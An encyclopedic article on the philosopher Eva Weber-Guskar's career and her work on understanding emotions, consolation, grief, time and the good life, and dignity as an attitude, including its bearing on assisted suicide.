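# Eva Weber-Guskar: career and work on emotions, dignity and emotional AI

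## Who is Eva Weber-Guskar, and how did she come to Bochum?

Eva Weber-Guskar, born in Munich in 1977, is a German philosopher and professor of ethics and the philosophy of emotions at Ruhr-Universität Bochum in western Germany. Her three monographs, all in German, are about what it means to understand an emotion (2009), human dignity (2016) and emotional AI (2024), meaning AI systems built to detect, evoke or simulate people's emotions. The AI book, *Gefühle der Zukunft* ("Feelings of the Future"), won the 2025 Tractatus, a 25,000-euro prize for philosophical essays from the Philosophicum Lech, an annual conference in the Austrian Alps. She also works on time and the good life and, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Profile of Professorship*, on medical ethics, moral psychology and aesthetics.

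### Studies, and a doctorate with Peter Bieri

According to the CV that Philosophicum Lech (2025) issued with the prize, she studied philosophy, comparative literature and political science at LMU Munich, the Sorbonne in Paris and Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. She received her doctorate from the Freie Universität Berlin in 2007 with a thesis on understanding emotions, which became her first book. She had already presented the material abroad in 2006, in a Geneva talk called "Chaotic Feelings and How to Understand Them", the earliest listed in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Talks/ Events*.

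Her supervisor was Peter Bieri (1944–2023), a philosopher from Bern better known as the novelist Pascal Mercier. *Nachruf auf Peter Bieri* (2023), the obituary from the German Society for Analytic Philosophy (GAP), describes language as the theme of his life, connecting his philosophy, novels and essays. *Laudatio auf Peter Bieri*, the speech given when he received the Lichtenberg Medal for 2006, singled out *Das Handwerk der Freiheit*, his book on free will, as the link between his university work and his wider public.

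Her list of talks includes one public event with Bieri after her doctorate, a discussion of his new book on the varieties of human dignity, *Eine Art zu leben*, at the Literary Center in Göttingen on 4 November 2013. A month earlier she had given a paper, also on dignity, at a Göttingen conference. Its title, "Würde als Haltung" ("Dignity as an Attitude"), later became the title of her second book.

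Bieri died on 27 June 2023. In an obituary that year, Weber-Guskar wrote that one of his successful books brought his gift for teaching philosophy to people outside the university who wonder and ask questions. She highlighted the interludes in which he explains his own method, because they encourage readers to try it on other problems. She and some fifty others, many of them well-known German philosophers, also signed a death notice, *Peter Bieri* (2023). Bieri's role as her supervisor does not by itself show how much her own views owe to him.

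### Göttingen and the habilitation

Weber-Guskar was at the University of Göttingen from 2008 to 2015, first as a research associate (a salaried, usually fixed-term post) and later on a scholarship, with teaching paid by the course. The change is fairly clear from Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Teaching at the RUB*, which, despite its title, is an archive of her teaching elsewhere. She taught two courses a term until summer 2010. From then until her last Göttingen seminar, in summer 2014, she taught at most one a term there, and in several terms none.

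Her first Göttingen course, in summer 2008, was on what emotions are. Other courses covered Hume on the passions, Spinoza's theory of the affects, shame and guilt, and moral sentimentalism, the family of views that base morality on feeling. She turned to dignity gradually, teaching a course on equality, justice and the value of the individual in 2009 and a seminar on human dignity in 2010. Also in 2010, she gave a talk in Mexico City titled "Values and Emotions. The Case of Human Dignity", so her work on dignity seems to have grown out of her work on emotions.

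She also spent a year as a visiting fellow at New York University. Her CV does not include the date, but 2011 is the best guess. She taught no courses between winter 2010/11 and summer 2012, and 2011 is the only year in which she did not run her usual evening events at Göttingen. She also gave a talk in St. Louis, Missouri, that year.

In 2014 she completed her habilitation at Göttingen. This post-doctoral qualification traditionally opens the way to a professorship in German-speaking countries. Candidates normally have to produce a second substantial piece of research, on a different topic from their doctorate, and the faculty then certifies that they can research and teach the subject independently. She wrote hers on the concept of human dignity and published a slightly revised version as *Würde als Haltung* in 2016.

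### Nine terms of temporary posts

A habilitation qualifies someone for a professorship but doesn't guarantee one, and German philosophy departments have few permanent jobs below that rank. Many people with the qualification therefore spend years as deputy professors, who stand in for a professor who is absent or not yet appointed, often one term at a time, or as guest professors, who are invited for a fixed period. Weber-Guskar held such posts from 2015 to 2019 and also taught single courses elsewhere.

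| Term | University | What she taught |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Berlin (university not specified) | one lecture course, three seminars |
| | Düsseldorf Art Academy | one block seminar |
| Winter 2015/16 | Vienna | two seminars |
| | Düsseldorf Art Academy | one block seminar |
| Summer 2016 | Humboldt-Universität, Berlin | one lecture course, two seminars, one colloquium |
| Winter 2016/17 | Freie Universität, Berlin | two seminars |
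| Spring 2017 | Zurich | two seminars, one colloquium |
| Autumn 2017 | Zurich (for medical students) | one seminar |
| | Bern | one seminar |
| Spring 2018 | Zurich | one seminar |
| Winter 2018/19 | Erlangen | one lecture course, two seminars |
| | ETH Zurich | one seminar |
| Spring 2019 | Basel | one seminar |
| Summer 2019 | Humboldt-Universität, Berlin | two seminars |

Her CV places her guest and deputy professorships in Berlin, Vienna, Zurich and Erlangen, and the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Eva Weber-Guskar* lists the same four cities. Neither gives the terms in which she held them, but her teaching loads give a fair idea. She taught four courses in Berlin in 2015 and four more in 2016, then three in Zurich in spring 2017 and three in Erlangen, which look like the workloads of someone filling a chair. She taught only one course each at Basel, ETH Zurich and the art academy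 in Düsseldorf. A short biographical note in the same Philosophicum Lech release also lists Bern among the guest professorships, but this is doubtful because her record there consists of one master's seminar on dignity in ethics, law and politics.

She taught courses on dignity five times in these years, in four cities, and Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* twice within a year, at Erlangen and then at Humboldt. Reusing courses is one of the few ways to save work when changing employer every few months. She also gave her first seminars on the ethics of artificial intelligence in winter 2018/19, and in 2019 she held research fellowships on digital topics in Berlin and Zurich.

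Weber-Guskar was 42 when she got the Bochum post, after a long but not unusually long wait. The University of Oldenburg's *Biographical data* describes another philosopher who completed a habilitation at Basel in 2008 and then deputised at Freiburg, Basel, Jena, Frankfurt and Giessen until 2016. Two careers are too few to generalise from, but they illustrate how late the main hurdle comes in the German system. A scholar can be past forty, with two books and every formal qualification, and still not know where next term's salary will come from.

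### The Heisenberg professorship

Weber-Guskar took up her Heisenberg professorship in December 2019. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, pays for these professorships for a limited period. Ruhr-Universität Bochum describes the programme as one for researchers who already meet all the requirements for a long-term professorship, and who use the time to pursue their own topics and prepare for a leading position. What happens after the funding ends depends on the university. University of Freiburg's *Heisenberg Professorship for Oliver Müller* (2017) describes a comparable case in philosophy, in which the funding was limited to five years, with the possibility of a tenured professorship afterwards. The scheme gives researchers in Weber-Guskar's position, who are qualified but have no permanent post, several years in one place, and it gives the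 university a professor at the DFG's expense before it has to commit itself.

Her post appears to have become permanent, as the programme intends. According to Philosophicum Lech, she held the Heisenberg professorship from 2019 to 2024 and has since been professor of ethics and the philosophy of emotions at the same institute. The CV does not mention tenure, but the professorship has continued under the same title since the DFG period ended. The university's English profile still lists her as Heisenberg Professor, but the most recent news on that page is from 2024.

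Time has been one of her main subjects at Bochum. In May 2021 she and the Göttingen philosopher Holmer Steinfath held an international conference, online, on time and the good life. Their announcement complained, mildly, that discussions of how to live usually treat time in only two ways, as the finite length of a life or as the hurry of a modern one. It proposed four further questions:

- what shape a life should have over its course, and why people prefer a happy ending;
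- how to use time;
- how to come to terms with its irretrievable flow;
- what relation to the past and the future a person needs in order to live well in the present.

One of her articles in this area, "Temporal textures: Time, meaning, and the good life", appeared in the *European Journal of Philosophy* in 2023, according to PhilPeople.

Her inaugural lecture, on 25 January 2023, combined her interest in time with her older interest in emotions. At German universities, this public introduction to the faculty can come years after the appointment. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Einladung zur Antrittsvorlesung* gives the title as "Warum enden Emotionen?" ("Why do emotions end?"), with a subtitle announcing a reflection on human temporality. For most of the previous year, she had given talks on the problem in Copenhagen, Göttingen, Berlin and Frankfurt, using grief as her example. The title of one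 Copenhagen talk, "When Grief Ends, Although Love Persists", sums up the puzzle well. The dead person is still dead and the mourner still loves them, so whatever made grief fitting at the start would seem to make it fitting now, yet grief usually passes. In another talk, she took up the practical question of how long one should mourn.

### Philosophy in public and in the profession

Weber-Guskar praised Bieri's ability to take philosophy to people outside the university, and she has worked at this herself in a more organised way than he did. She is a founding member of the editorial team of PhilPublica, a web portal for philosophy in the German-language media. A working group of the two main German philosophical societies, DGPhil and GAP, devised it. According to Philosophie.ch's *PhilPublica*, the portal collects pieces that academic philosophers have published or broadcast elsewhere and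 links to the originals, creating an archive that anyone can search by name or keyword. It does not commission articles. PhilPublica also runs workshops in which journalists teach younger philosophers journalism. In September 2023, editors from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Die Zeit* taught participants how to review a philosophical book for a newspaper's arts pages.

Since autumn 2023 she has led "Denkraum" ("room for thought"), a series of conversations at the theatre in Oberhausen, near Bochum, each starting from a play. In June 2024 she and the Swiss philosopher Barbara Bleisch discussed love between parents, children and siblings, starting from Asja Krsmanović's *Sauer*. Students from Bochum helped to organise the event. Her other public appearances include philosophy for children in Göttingen, a philosophy slam in Düsseldorf and, in November 2019, a panel at Harvard Law School with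 the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, on the ethics of digital transformation.

Weber-Guskar led a sub-project of Bildersturm ("Iconoclasm"), which ran from 2023 to 2025 with funding from the federal research ministry and aimed to break the image of the philosopher as a man. Thirteen philosophers and three psychologists at seven German universities took part. According to the project's poster, women are scarce in philosophy partly because of a lack of female role models and partly because of a confrontational style of discussion. The project proposed to make past and present philosophical work by women visible and to suggest equality measures supported by both evidence and ethical argument.

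So one group worked on new voices in the canon and another on women thinkers for school teaching, according to the programme in TU Dresden's *Jahreskonferenz des BMBF-Verbunds Bildersturm* (2024). The psychologists studied what helps women to stay in academic philosophy. A further strand dealt with fairness, including fairness to men, and led to a guide for university teachers, Universität Göttingen's *Frauen in der Philosophie fördern*. The guide answers the five main objections to promoting women in the subject, such as the objection that these measures go against the values of scholarship. This is a sensible way to address colleagues who doubt the whole enterprise. The project also produced a podcast on the history of the canon and, with GAP, a series of short explanatory videos.

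In March 2025, Weber-Guskar gave the keynote at the closing conference of the joint project "Bildersturm" in Göttingen. She spoke on making academic philosophy visible. In Universität Göttingen's announcement, *Abschlusstagung des Verbundprojektes „Bildersturm“*, the talk's subtitle presents her own *Gefühle der Zukunft* as a lesson in how to do this.

Like her research, her editorial work covers both ethics and technology. She sits on the advisory board of the *Zeitschrift für Ethik und Moralphilosophie*, a German journal of ethics and moral philosophy, and is an associate editor of the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, a journal about robots that interact with people.

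## What has she argued about understanding emotions?

Weber-Guskar wrote her dissertation while philosophers were debating what emotions are. Someone who is afraid of a dog typically has a pounding heart, sees the dog as dangerous and wants to get away, and philosophers disagree about which of these is the fear. William James thought that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body, so the heart pounds first and the fear is the feeling of it pounding. Martha Nussbaum takes emotions to be judgements that something important to one's own life is at stake. Sabine Döring thinks they are more like perceptions, because the dog can still look dangerous to someone who knows it is harmless, just as an optical illusion persists when one knows the trick. Peter Goldie saw emotions as processes in which thoughts, feelings and bodily changes unfold over time and are connected like the parts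 of a story.

In *Emotion, Wahrnehmung und evaluative Erkenntnis*, Müller describes a general turn away from the judgement view, because equating an emotion with a belief seems to leave out what the emotion feels like. But a purely bodily view like James's has trouble explaining how emotions can have objects. People are afraid of dogs and angry at drivers, whereas an itch is not about anything. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Döring's *Philosophie der Gefühle* (2009), an anthology from the same year as Weber-Guskar's book, begins with a part on emotions and their objects.

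The title of the first chapter of Weber-Guskar's book, "Emotions between sensations and value judgements", sums up her position. In *Consolation* (2014), an article that refers back to this chapter, she describes emotions as "qualitatively experienced attitudes" in which we more or less perceive something as valuable for us in a certain way. "Valuable" covers bad as well as good, so being sad means having an unpleasant feeling in which we take something as a loss. Emotions differ from beliefs and desires because they have a felt quality, and from itches because they refer to the world. Moods such as melancholy are vaguer, because everything looks dim to a melancholic person, who cannot say exactly why. Emotions also usually bring a motive to act and a bodily expression. This view is close to Döring's, but Weber-Guskar only compares emotions with perceptions and does not equate them. She thinks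 that being moved by something involves a person in the world far more than registering a fact does.

### *Die Klarheit der Gefühle*

In *Die Klarheit der Gefühle* ("The Clarity of Feelings", 2009), Weber-Guskar asks what it means to understand an emotion, one's own or someone else's, how such understanding works and how far it can go. She divides this into four questions: which emotion it is, why it arose, what effects it has and how genuine it is. In a made-up case that shows how much these questions differ, two friends apply for the same job, and at the party for the one who gets it, the other is short with everybody.

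- What emotion is it? She puts it down to tiredness. It could be disappointment, which is about the job she missed, or envy, which is about her friend having it.
- Why did it arise? His success set it off, but she might have been pleased for him if she had not always thought herself the better candidate.
- What does it bring about? She leaves early, and he starts to avoid her.
- How genuine is it? She also told him she was delighted. She may have put this on for the evening, or she may have meant it and been envious as well.

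In 2007, the year of her doctorate, Weber-Guskar gave a talk in Barcelona that Ruhr-Universität Bochum lists as "Genuine Emotions and the Character of a Person". Judging by the title, she seems to have thought that whether an emotion is genuine depends partly on how it fits the person who has it, and not only on whether they are pretending.

The book explains emotion and understanding in terms of each other. On Weber-Guskar's view, understanding an emotion requires grasping both how the situation matters to the person and how that feels. The reasoning can be reconstructed as follows. If an emotion were only a sensation, understanding it would mean finding its cause, as a doctor finds the cause of a rash. If it were only a judgement, knowing what the person believes would be enough. How we understand emotions is also evidence about what they are. For example, we ask people for their reasons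 for being angry but never for their reasons for itching.

To understand one of a person's emotions, we also need to know something about their other emotions. In the 2014 article, Weber-Guskar borrows the American philosopher Bennett Helm's idea that a person's emotions about the same thing form a pattern. If someone is happy whenever he sees a person he loves, but doesn't mourn when she dies, we need to hear more before we can understand him.

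Weber-Guskar links clarity about feelings to good relationships and a self-determined life. At the party, the successful friend can do something about the woman's envy, such as talk to her about it, but not about a coldness he cannot explain. And if she mistakes her envy for tiredness, she may turn down his offer to work together out of envy while believing that she simply needs a rest.

Publicity for the book quotes two reviewers, both favourable, as one would expect. Jan Slaby, a philosopher of emotion, praised her for revealing many connections and for writing so vividly that readers start thinking for themselves. Sebastian Knöpker, in the journal *psycho-logik*, recommended the book more narrowly, to those who want to go deeper into the subject within practical philosophy. Philosophie.ch's *Jan Slaby (slaby)* lists a five-page piece by Slaby from the same journal issue as the review,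 and it is almost certainly that review. Its title, which translates roughly as "Understanding that changes dynamic feelings", raises a difficulty for any account of understanding oneself. A woman who realises that she is envious may feel ashamed, or less envious, so that her emotion is no longer quite the one she understood. Weber-Guskar returned to this issue in Edinburgh in 2015, in a talk called "Can thoughts destroy emotions?".

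### Consolation

After the book, Weber-Guskar turned to states that philosophers of emotion had mostly overlooked. She gave talks on awe in 2014 and 2015 and one on patience, with Claudia Blöser, in 2024. She has developed her account of consolation most fully. She found consolation missing from lists of the emotions from Aristotle to Kant and from recent handbooks. Theologians and nursing researchers write about it, but mainly about how to give it.

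Weber-Guskar gives little weight to the argument from tradition against counting consolation as an emotion, since everyone may have overlooked the same thing. She also rejects the objection that consolation is something people give, because people also bring joy, and joy is an emotion. She gives more attention to the objection that a consoled person feels nothing in particular. On that view, consolation is only the end of grief, a neutral interval before new joys.

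Her main counterexample is a woman who loses someone close to her in a car accident and, after the first days of shock, needs consolation. Weber-Guskar thinks the woman does not want her grief to stop. Grief contains an appreciation of the person who died, and simply getting rid of it would deny that appreciation. It would also erase a main point of orientation in what Weber-Guskar calls a "personal value-landscape". The woman wants to be able to live with her loss, which is a changed emotional state rather than the absence of one.

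A second example works less well. A boy hurts his knee. His father gives him a plaster, some kind words and a chocolate, and the boy runs back to his game. Weber-Guskar points out that the knee may hurt until evening, so the father has made the pain bearable without removing it. But perhaps the boy has just stopped thinking about his knee. That would be distraction, which she distinguishes from consolation. She allows for doubts about this example and says the bereavement example is enough for her thesis.

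Even the bereavement example shows only that a consoled person still feels something, which might be a milder grief. To show that consolation is an emotion in its own right, Weber-Guskar goes through the features of emotions. Consolation feels different from relief. A parent who learns that their child was the only one unharmed in a bus accident relaxes completely, while a consoled person relaxes only up to a point, as if in a warm, dark place. Consolation also has its own motives. A person deep in grief may want nobody to touch the dead person's room, and a person who has left grief behind does not care what happens to it. A consoled person keeps the furniture but lets someone who needs the room use it.

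She again draws on Helm to explain the intentionality of consolation. Consolation has an object, which is whoever or whatever consoles, and a focus, which is one's own misfortune. It also has a "formal object", the property that the emotion attributes to its object, which here is that it lessens the pain. This property defines the type of emotion and is the same in every case, while the object and focus can vary. One may need consolation for a particular blow, as in Seneca's letter to a grieving mother, or for the human condition, as Boethius did in prison. One may find it in a friend, a piece of music, a prayer or philosophy.

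The definition is too broad, however. Getting drunk also lessens the pain in a pleasant way, and a hasty new relationship may too. Weber-Guskar excludes both as self-deception, because they avoid suffering that should become part of a reorganised life. She is surely right, but then consolation requires facing the loss as well as lessening the pain.

Weber-Guskar holds that emotions can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false, and consolation can also be inappropriate in other ways. For example, someone may take comfort in a conversation and later learn that the sympathetic listener only wanted a share of the inheritance. When nobody has the facts wrong, as when one mourner loves a piece of music and another finds it kitsch, she judges an emotion by whether it coheres with the person's other emotions.

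Weber-Guskar finds further support in what people say helps. Talking about a replacement does not help with a serious loss, and saying "it's not so bad" helps little. It is better to acknowledge the misfortune and then point to what the person still has to live for, or just to be there. These responses change grief without removing it, as her account would predict. The evidence is thin, as she says herself. It comes largely from personal reports, texts on pastoral care and a small nursing study about suicidal patients, in which ten of the eighteen people giving consolation were priests.

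### Moods in crowds

Weber-Guskar turned to moods in "Moved by Masses?" (2017). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, people have often claimed that crowds behave worse than individuals, but nobody has fully explained why, and shared moods may play a crucial role. She draws partly on a film by Burhan Qurbani about the 1992 Rostock riots, when a crowd attacked a building that housed asylum seekers and Vietnamese workers.

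Weber-Guskar argues that each person in a crowd feels its mood, which spreads by resonance, as one string starts to vibrate when another sounds nearby. The classic explanation comes from Gustave Le Bon, who wrote in the 1890s that people in a mass become like savages and follow unconscious instincts. Weber-Guskar's account doesn't rely on such instincts, or on a group mind that has the mood in place of its members. She limits the account to moods that belong to one place and last a few hours at most. She argues that such a mood can change how people understand themselves as moral agents.

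This fits the bystander who came to look and ended up throwing stones. It is less useful for the neo-Nazis in the same crowd, who had come to riot and whom she treats separately as a more uniform group. She also leaves open whether her conditions are sufficient for a shared mood to arise, and says that the tendency to act blindly needs more research. A footnote in *What are public moods*, a paper on why social scientists find such moods hard to capture, cites her article as a rare and "path-breaking" philosophical treatment.

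### Why grief ends

Weber-Guskar's recent work on emotions is about how long they last. In the abstract of "Zur Zeitlichkeit von Emotionen" ("On the temporality of emotions", 2025), on PhilPeople, she writes that philosophers of emotion have considered time in two ways at most. They mostly assume that emotions are episodes, and some, like Goldie, explain them through narrative. She proposes three new sets of questions.

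The puzzle about grief from her inaugural lecture also concerns understanding emotions in the sense of her first book. If grief ends while its reason remains, its end looks like something that merely happens to the mourner, as a cold clears up. According to Leipzig University's announcement of a talk she gave in January 2025, her answer is that the reason for an emotion, rightly understood, does not usually last for ever, so the emotion's passing is intelligible.

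Weber-Guskar's 2014 article suggests one possible reason other than the death itself. She describes a loss there as something that "takes something important out of my life". After some years, the mourner may have rebuilt her life so that the death no longer leaves the same hole in it, though she loves the dead person as before. This would also remove an apparent conflict with Weber-Guskar's claim that getting rid of grief denies the dead person's value. She was objecting to grief that stops at once, and in a footnote she accepts that consolation may eventually lead to overcoming grief completely.

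This reading makes grief too much about the mourner. Parents who lose a child also grieve for the years the child will not have, and rebuilding their own lives does not change that. Emotions also do not all fade in the same way, as Weber-Guskar acknowledges in the title of one of her 2022 talks in Copenhagen, "When Grief Ends and Anger Resists".

### Time and a meaningful life

She has made a related argument about the good life. Philosophers usually assess a life by its well-being, meaning or morality, and in "Sinn und Zeit" ("Meaning and time", 2022) she argues that meaning depends on time. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she starts from the American philosopher Susan Wolf's view that a life has meaning when a person is lovingly engaged in worthwhile things. Weber-Guskar calls this account "timeless". It would not distinguish between two people who do equally worthwhile things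 with equal love, even if one person's projects each grow out of the last and the other's are unconnected. In "Temporal textures" (2023), she argues that an account that includes time avoids some objections to existing theories of meaning.

She has also approached the question through illness. *Zeitstillstand, Zyklus und Zirkel* (2021) begins with Piet Kuiper, a Dutch psychiatrist who treated depressed patients for years and then became depressed himself. He counted the standstill of time among the worst torments of his illness. In a 2023 article, Weber-Guskar treats this as the extreme form of something healthy people experience more mildly, and so as a matter for theories of the good life. Kuiper's case is good evidence that a disturbed relation to time can make a life go badly. It is weaker evidence for her claim in "Sinn und Zeit", which is about meaning, because torment is primarily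 a loss of well-being.

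## What does she mean by calling dignity an attitude?

The German constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable, yet seriously ill people often fear losing theirs. Weber-Guskar notes in *Deciding with dignity* (2019) that in Oregon, where assisted suicide is legal, 96 of the 143 patients in the state's 2017 figures gave loss of dignity as a reason for wanting to die. According to *A bioethical perspective on the meanings behind a wish to hasten death*, a review of research with patients, people feel this loss particularly when they depend on others for basic care or lose control of bodily functions. *Public reasoning about voluntary assisted dying*, an analysis of submissions to the parliament of Queensland, found that supporters of assisted dying used the word "dignity" significantly more often than opponents. The supporters seemed to mean keeping one's self-respect and avoiding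 humiliation.

In *Menschenwürde* (2017), a volume of essays they edited together, Weber-Guskar and Mario Brandhorst of Göttingen explain that "inviolable" can mean two things. It can mean that nobody is allowed to violate dignity, even if people do so every day. It can also mean that nobody can lose dignity, in which case the patients in Oregon feared something impossible.

### Dignity as a value and as a status

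The view of dignity as a value goes back to Kant. Unlike a car or anything else with a price, a person can't be replaced by something equally good. Kant thought that humans have this absolute worth because practical reason enables them to act morally. This worth can't be added up across people, so we may not violate one person's dignity to protect that of a hundred others. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2006 about a law allowing the state to shoot down hijacked passenger planes if this would save more people. In a passage that Weber-Guskar quotes in *Status oder Wert?*, the court objected that shooting down a plane would deny its passengers the value that humans have for their own sake.

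On the other common view, dignity is a status that gives a person claims on others. The Zurich philosopher Peter Schaber compares it to the office of a judge, who has the power to give a binding verdict. Human dignity, unlike a judge's office, cannot be given up. It consists in having the say over what others may do to you, including who may touch you, and people violate it when they treat you as if you had no say.

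Both views hold that nobody can lose dignity, so they explain the patient's fear of losing it as a fear of disrespect. This makes sense if her nurses talk about her as though she were not in the room, but less sense if they are considerate and she cannot bear having to be washed, because then nobody has disrespected her.

### From value and status to attitude

Weber-Guskar first tried to combine the two views. Her congress paper *Status oder Wert?* ("Status or value?") starts with the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks modern societies extended to everyone the high rank once held by the nobility. She objects that a high rank needs a lower one, so a nobility cannot include everybody. Ranking humans above other animals would provide a lower rank, but it would give dignity to the species, whereas arguments about torture concern the individual victim. And if the status consists only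 in having rights, the word "dignity" adds nothing to the list of rights. Schaber had earlier singled out one right, the right not to be humiliated. Weber-Guskar suspects this is circular, because it seems hard to explain humiliation without mentioning dignity.

Weber-Guskar prefers the idea, which she finds in Rainer Forst and Stephen Darwall, that dignity is membership in a community whose members must be able to justify their actions to one another. To explain why people have this membership, Jürgen Habermas appeals to the absolute value of the person. She objects that this makes "dignity" mean both a value and the status that the value justifies, and that it assumes values can exist independently of anyone who values things. She proposes instead that a person's dignity is the value that person has for the other members of a moral community, and that being valuable to them is what makes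 someone a member.

This solves the problem of the two meanings but creates another. If dignity depends on being valued by others, an outcast whom everyone despises seems to have no dignity for them to violate. Weber-Guskar denies that her view leads to simple relativism and says that communities can criticise each other's norms. But she leaves for later work the details needed to answer the outcast objection.

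The proposal also assumes that people can value each other simply as people. Her 2013 article "Vom Wert und der Würde des Menschen" ("On the value and dignity of the human being") examines how this is possible. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she approaches the question through the practice of valuing, which consists of dispositions to act and to feel. Someone who values a friend worries when she is ill and can say what he values in her, such as her wit or their twenty years of friendship. He can't say this about a stranger on a train, so it is unclear how one can value a particular person for her own sake, regardless of her qualities and achievements and without any relationship to her.

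By the time of *Würde als Haltung* (2016), Weber-Guskar had stopped explaining dignity as a value or a status. In her chapter in the volume with Brandhorst, she turns two of her earlier complaints into a general dilemma, arguing that philosophers who use dignity to justify moral norms either give the word two meanings or do not need it.

### Agreement with oneself

The German word *Haltung* means both attitude and bearing. Weber-Guskar uses it for a way of relating to oneself that shows in how one feels, acts and thinks. She compares it to Aristotle's *hexis*, a settled disposition such as a virtue. Unlike courage, which regulates fear, dignity regulates a person's emotions as a whole and her dispositions to act.

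Her argument, which she summarises in the 2019 article, has roughly five steps:

1. People speak of losing dignity and of regaining it, and they are not just speaking loosely. In this sense, dignity is a condition that a person may or may not be in.
2. Older accounts included such a condition. Cicero thought that all humans are capable of dignity because they have reason, but possess it only insofar as they use their reason. For theologians, humans had dignity in the full sense only if they lived up to being made in God's image.
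3. Weber-Guskar keeps this structure, but she uses "dignity" only for the condition and not for the capacity to reach it.
4. She does not think that the standards have to come from public office, God or reason. Someone who acts with dignity meets certain standards and, she thinks, is thereby in harmony with herself.
5. The standards therefore come from the person's self-image, meaning her ideas, often unspoken, about how she ought to be. She has dignity when her feelings, actions and convictions agree with it.

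A self-image in this sense mostly marks what a person could not bear to do or suffer while still seeing herself as the same person. Suppose a teacher thinks of herself as someone who would never betray a colleague. Her headmaster threatens to dismiss her unless she signs a false complaint against one, and she signs. On Weber-Guskar's account, she has lost some of her dignity, and she and the headmaster share the responsibility. If she later withdraws the complaint, she may regain it.

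Dignity in this sense differs from self-determination. Being able to decide for herself helps a person live up to her self-image, but she may also manage it through luck or other people's help. Weber-Guskar points out that the Oregon figures list loss of autonomy separately, at 87.4 per cent. On these numbers, at least 29 of the 143 patients must have named autonomy but not dignity. But more than half must have named both, so the figures are weaker evidence about what people mean by the words.

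Weber-Guskar also reverses the usual relation between dignity and morality. On the value and status views, certain norms apply because people have dignity. On her view, dignity is part of a good life, and norms should help people attain and keep it. The claim to protection therefore needs a separate moral premise, that nobody may deny another human being a basic condition of a good life. She thinks this premise is justified independently of dignity.

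She needs the moral premise partly to answer an objection she raises herself. A murderer might say that killing is part of his self-image and demand support in living up to it. Weber-Guskar answers that only some self-images have a moral claim to respect. Such self-images must come from education and critical reflection on it, and the person must be able to explain them to others and be willing to revise them in response to moral criticism.

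This deals with the murderer, but a harder case is a woman who has learned from childhood to rank herself below her husband. She lives fully in line with this view and can explain it. Weber-Guskar could say that the woman has not reflected critically enough. But if she has reflected and still agrees, either she lives with dignity or the standard for dignity does not come only from her own self-image.

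### What the account implies for assisted suicide

The philosopher David Velleman uses the value view to argue against suicide. He reasons that if a person has absolute worth, no suffering can outweigh it. Schaber and Holger Baumann use the status view to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a person has a right to life and can waive it, so she may allow someone to help her die, and others violate her dignity if they insist that nobody may help.

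At first, Weber-Guskar's account does not settle the question of assisted suicide, because it concerns keeping or regaining dignity within a life, not whether to end that life. She considers applying it to dying, since someone might want to die at home, conscious and able to say goodbye. But it is debatable whether dying is part of life, and many people who want assisted suicide fear a life without dignity as well as an undignified death.

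Her solution is to separate whether an act is permissible from whether there are good reasons for it. The status view supports permitting assisted suicide, but a permissible act can still be a bad idea. For example, a young man whose first love has left him may waive his right to life, and so may someone with an incurable illness who has only a short and painful time left. Weber-Guskar thinks only the second case gives others a good reason to help beyond the person's own wish.

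Weber-Guskar argues that dignity is the criterion for such reasons. Dagmar Fenner had already proposed this in a book on the ethics of suicide, but Weber-Guskar considers Fenner's concept of "inner dignity" vague. On the attitude account, the question is whether a person's life can still reach a minimum of agreement with their self-image. Failing to be the parent or doctor they wanted to be is not a sufficient reason, because the question concerns their life as a whole. Other people can discuss the decision with them because the self-image has cultural and general human elements as well as individual ones.

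Weber-Guskar wants this discussion in every case, first to help the person find a new understanding of herself. A young athlete who will need a wheelchair permanently after a car accident may find another profession or hobby that gives her joy. Dignity is a reason for ending a person's life only if neither her circumstances nor her self-image can change and too little time remains to hope for a surprise. Weber-Guskar refers to *Simon's Choice*, a documentary about an active businessman with ALS, a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control movement. He bore the illness for longer than expected, but went to an assisted-suicide organisation in Switzerland after he could no longer speak and his hands failed, leaving him unable to write.

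The account does not allow anyone to decide for another person that her life should end. The right to life does not depend on how good a life is, and the argument about reasons applies only when someone asks for help. The account does not give a general answer for any particular illness. Weber-Guskar leaves open whether and how a law could require the conversations she describes.

Her criterion is better at ruling out hasty reasons for wanting to die than at including all the good ones. Someone in constant, untreatable pain might bear it exactly as they always hoped they would, and so keep their dignity, yet still seem to have a good reason for wanting to die. Baumann and Schaber mention an argument from mercy for unbearable suffering, and Weber-Guskar probably needs one too. Ralf Stoecker has also considered an argument from dignity as an attitude and concludes that it provides no good reason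 for assisted suicide. Weber-Guskar replies in a footnote that he confuses dignity with honour, but leaves the argument for another article.

### Is harmony necessary?

Jochen Schmidt responded directly to her book in *Leben in Würde als Leben in Übereinstimmung mit sich selbst?* (2021), published in the theological ethics journal *Zeitschrift für Evangelische Ethik*. He accepts her concept in principle but draws on theological sources to extend it to people who are, or appear to be, at odds with themselves.

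Weber-Guskar partly answers this in her 2019 article, where she requires only a minimum of agreement, not perfection. That covers ordinary failings, but inner conflict can also make someone's conduct dignified. A soldier who has always prided himself on obedience may refuse an order to shoot civilians and feel like a traitor for it. Weber-Guskar could say that he is revising his self-image, which her account allows. But when he refuses, he has not yet revised it, and he already seems to be acting with dignity. Schmidt's extension therefore looks justified.

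### Does anyone need the concept?

Rüdiger Bittner would give up the idea of human dignity altogether. In his chapter for the 2017 volume, as Brandhorst and Weber-Guskar summarise it, he argues that humans find their way by reason and bats by echolocation, and that this difference does not place humans above bats. He also argues that morality and law would lose nothing without the idea of dignity. People can explain more clearly and honestly why they oppose torture, discrimination and exploitation without using the word, and legal rights would remain valid because a political process established them.

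Weber-Guskar can accept much of this, since she does not use dignity to justify moral norms either, but she does not think the word is empty. Bittner might answer that agreement with oneself is already called integrity. But people usually lose their integrity through something they do, and the patient who cannot bear to be washed has done nothing. If the loss she fears is real, a word for it is useful.

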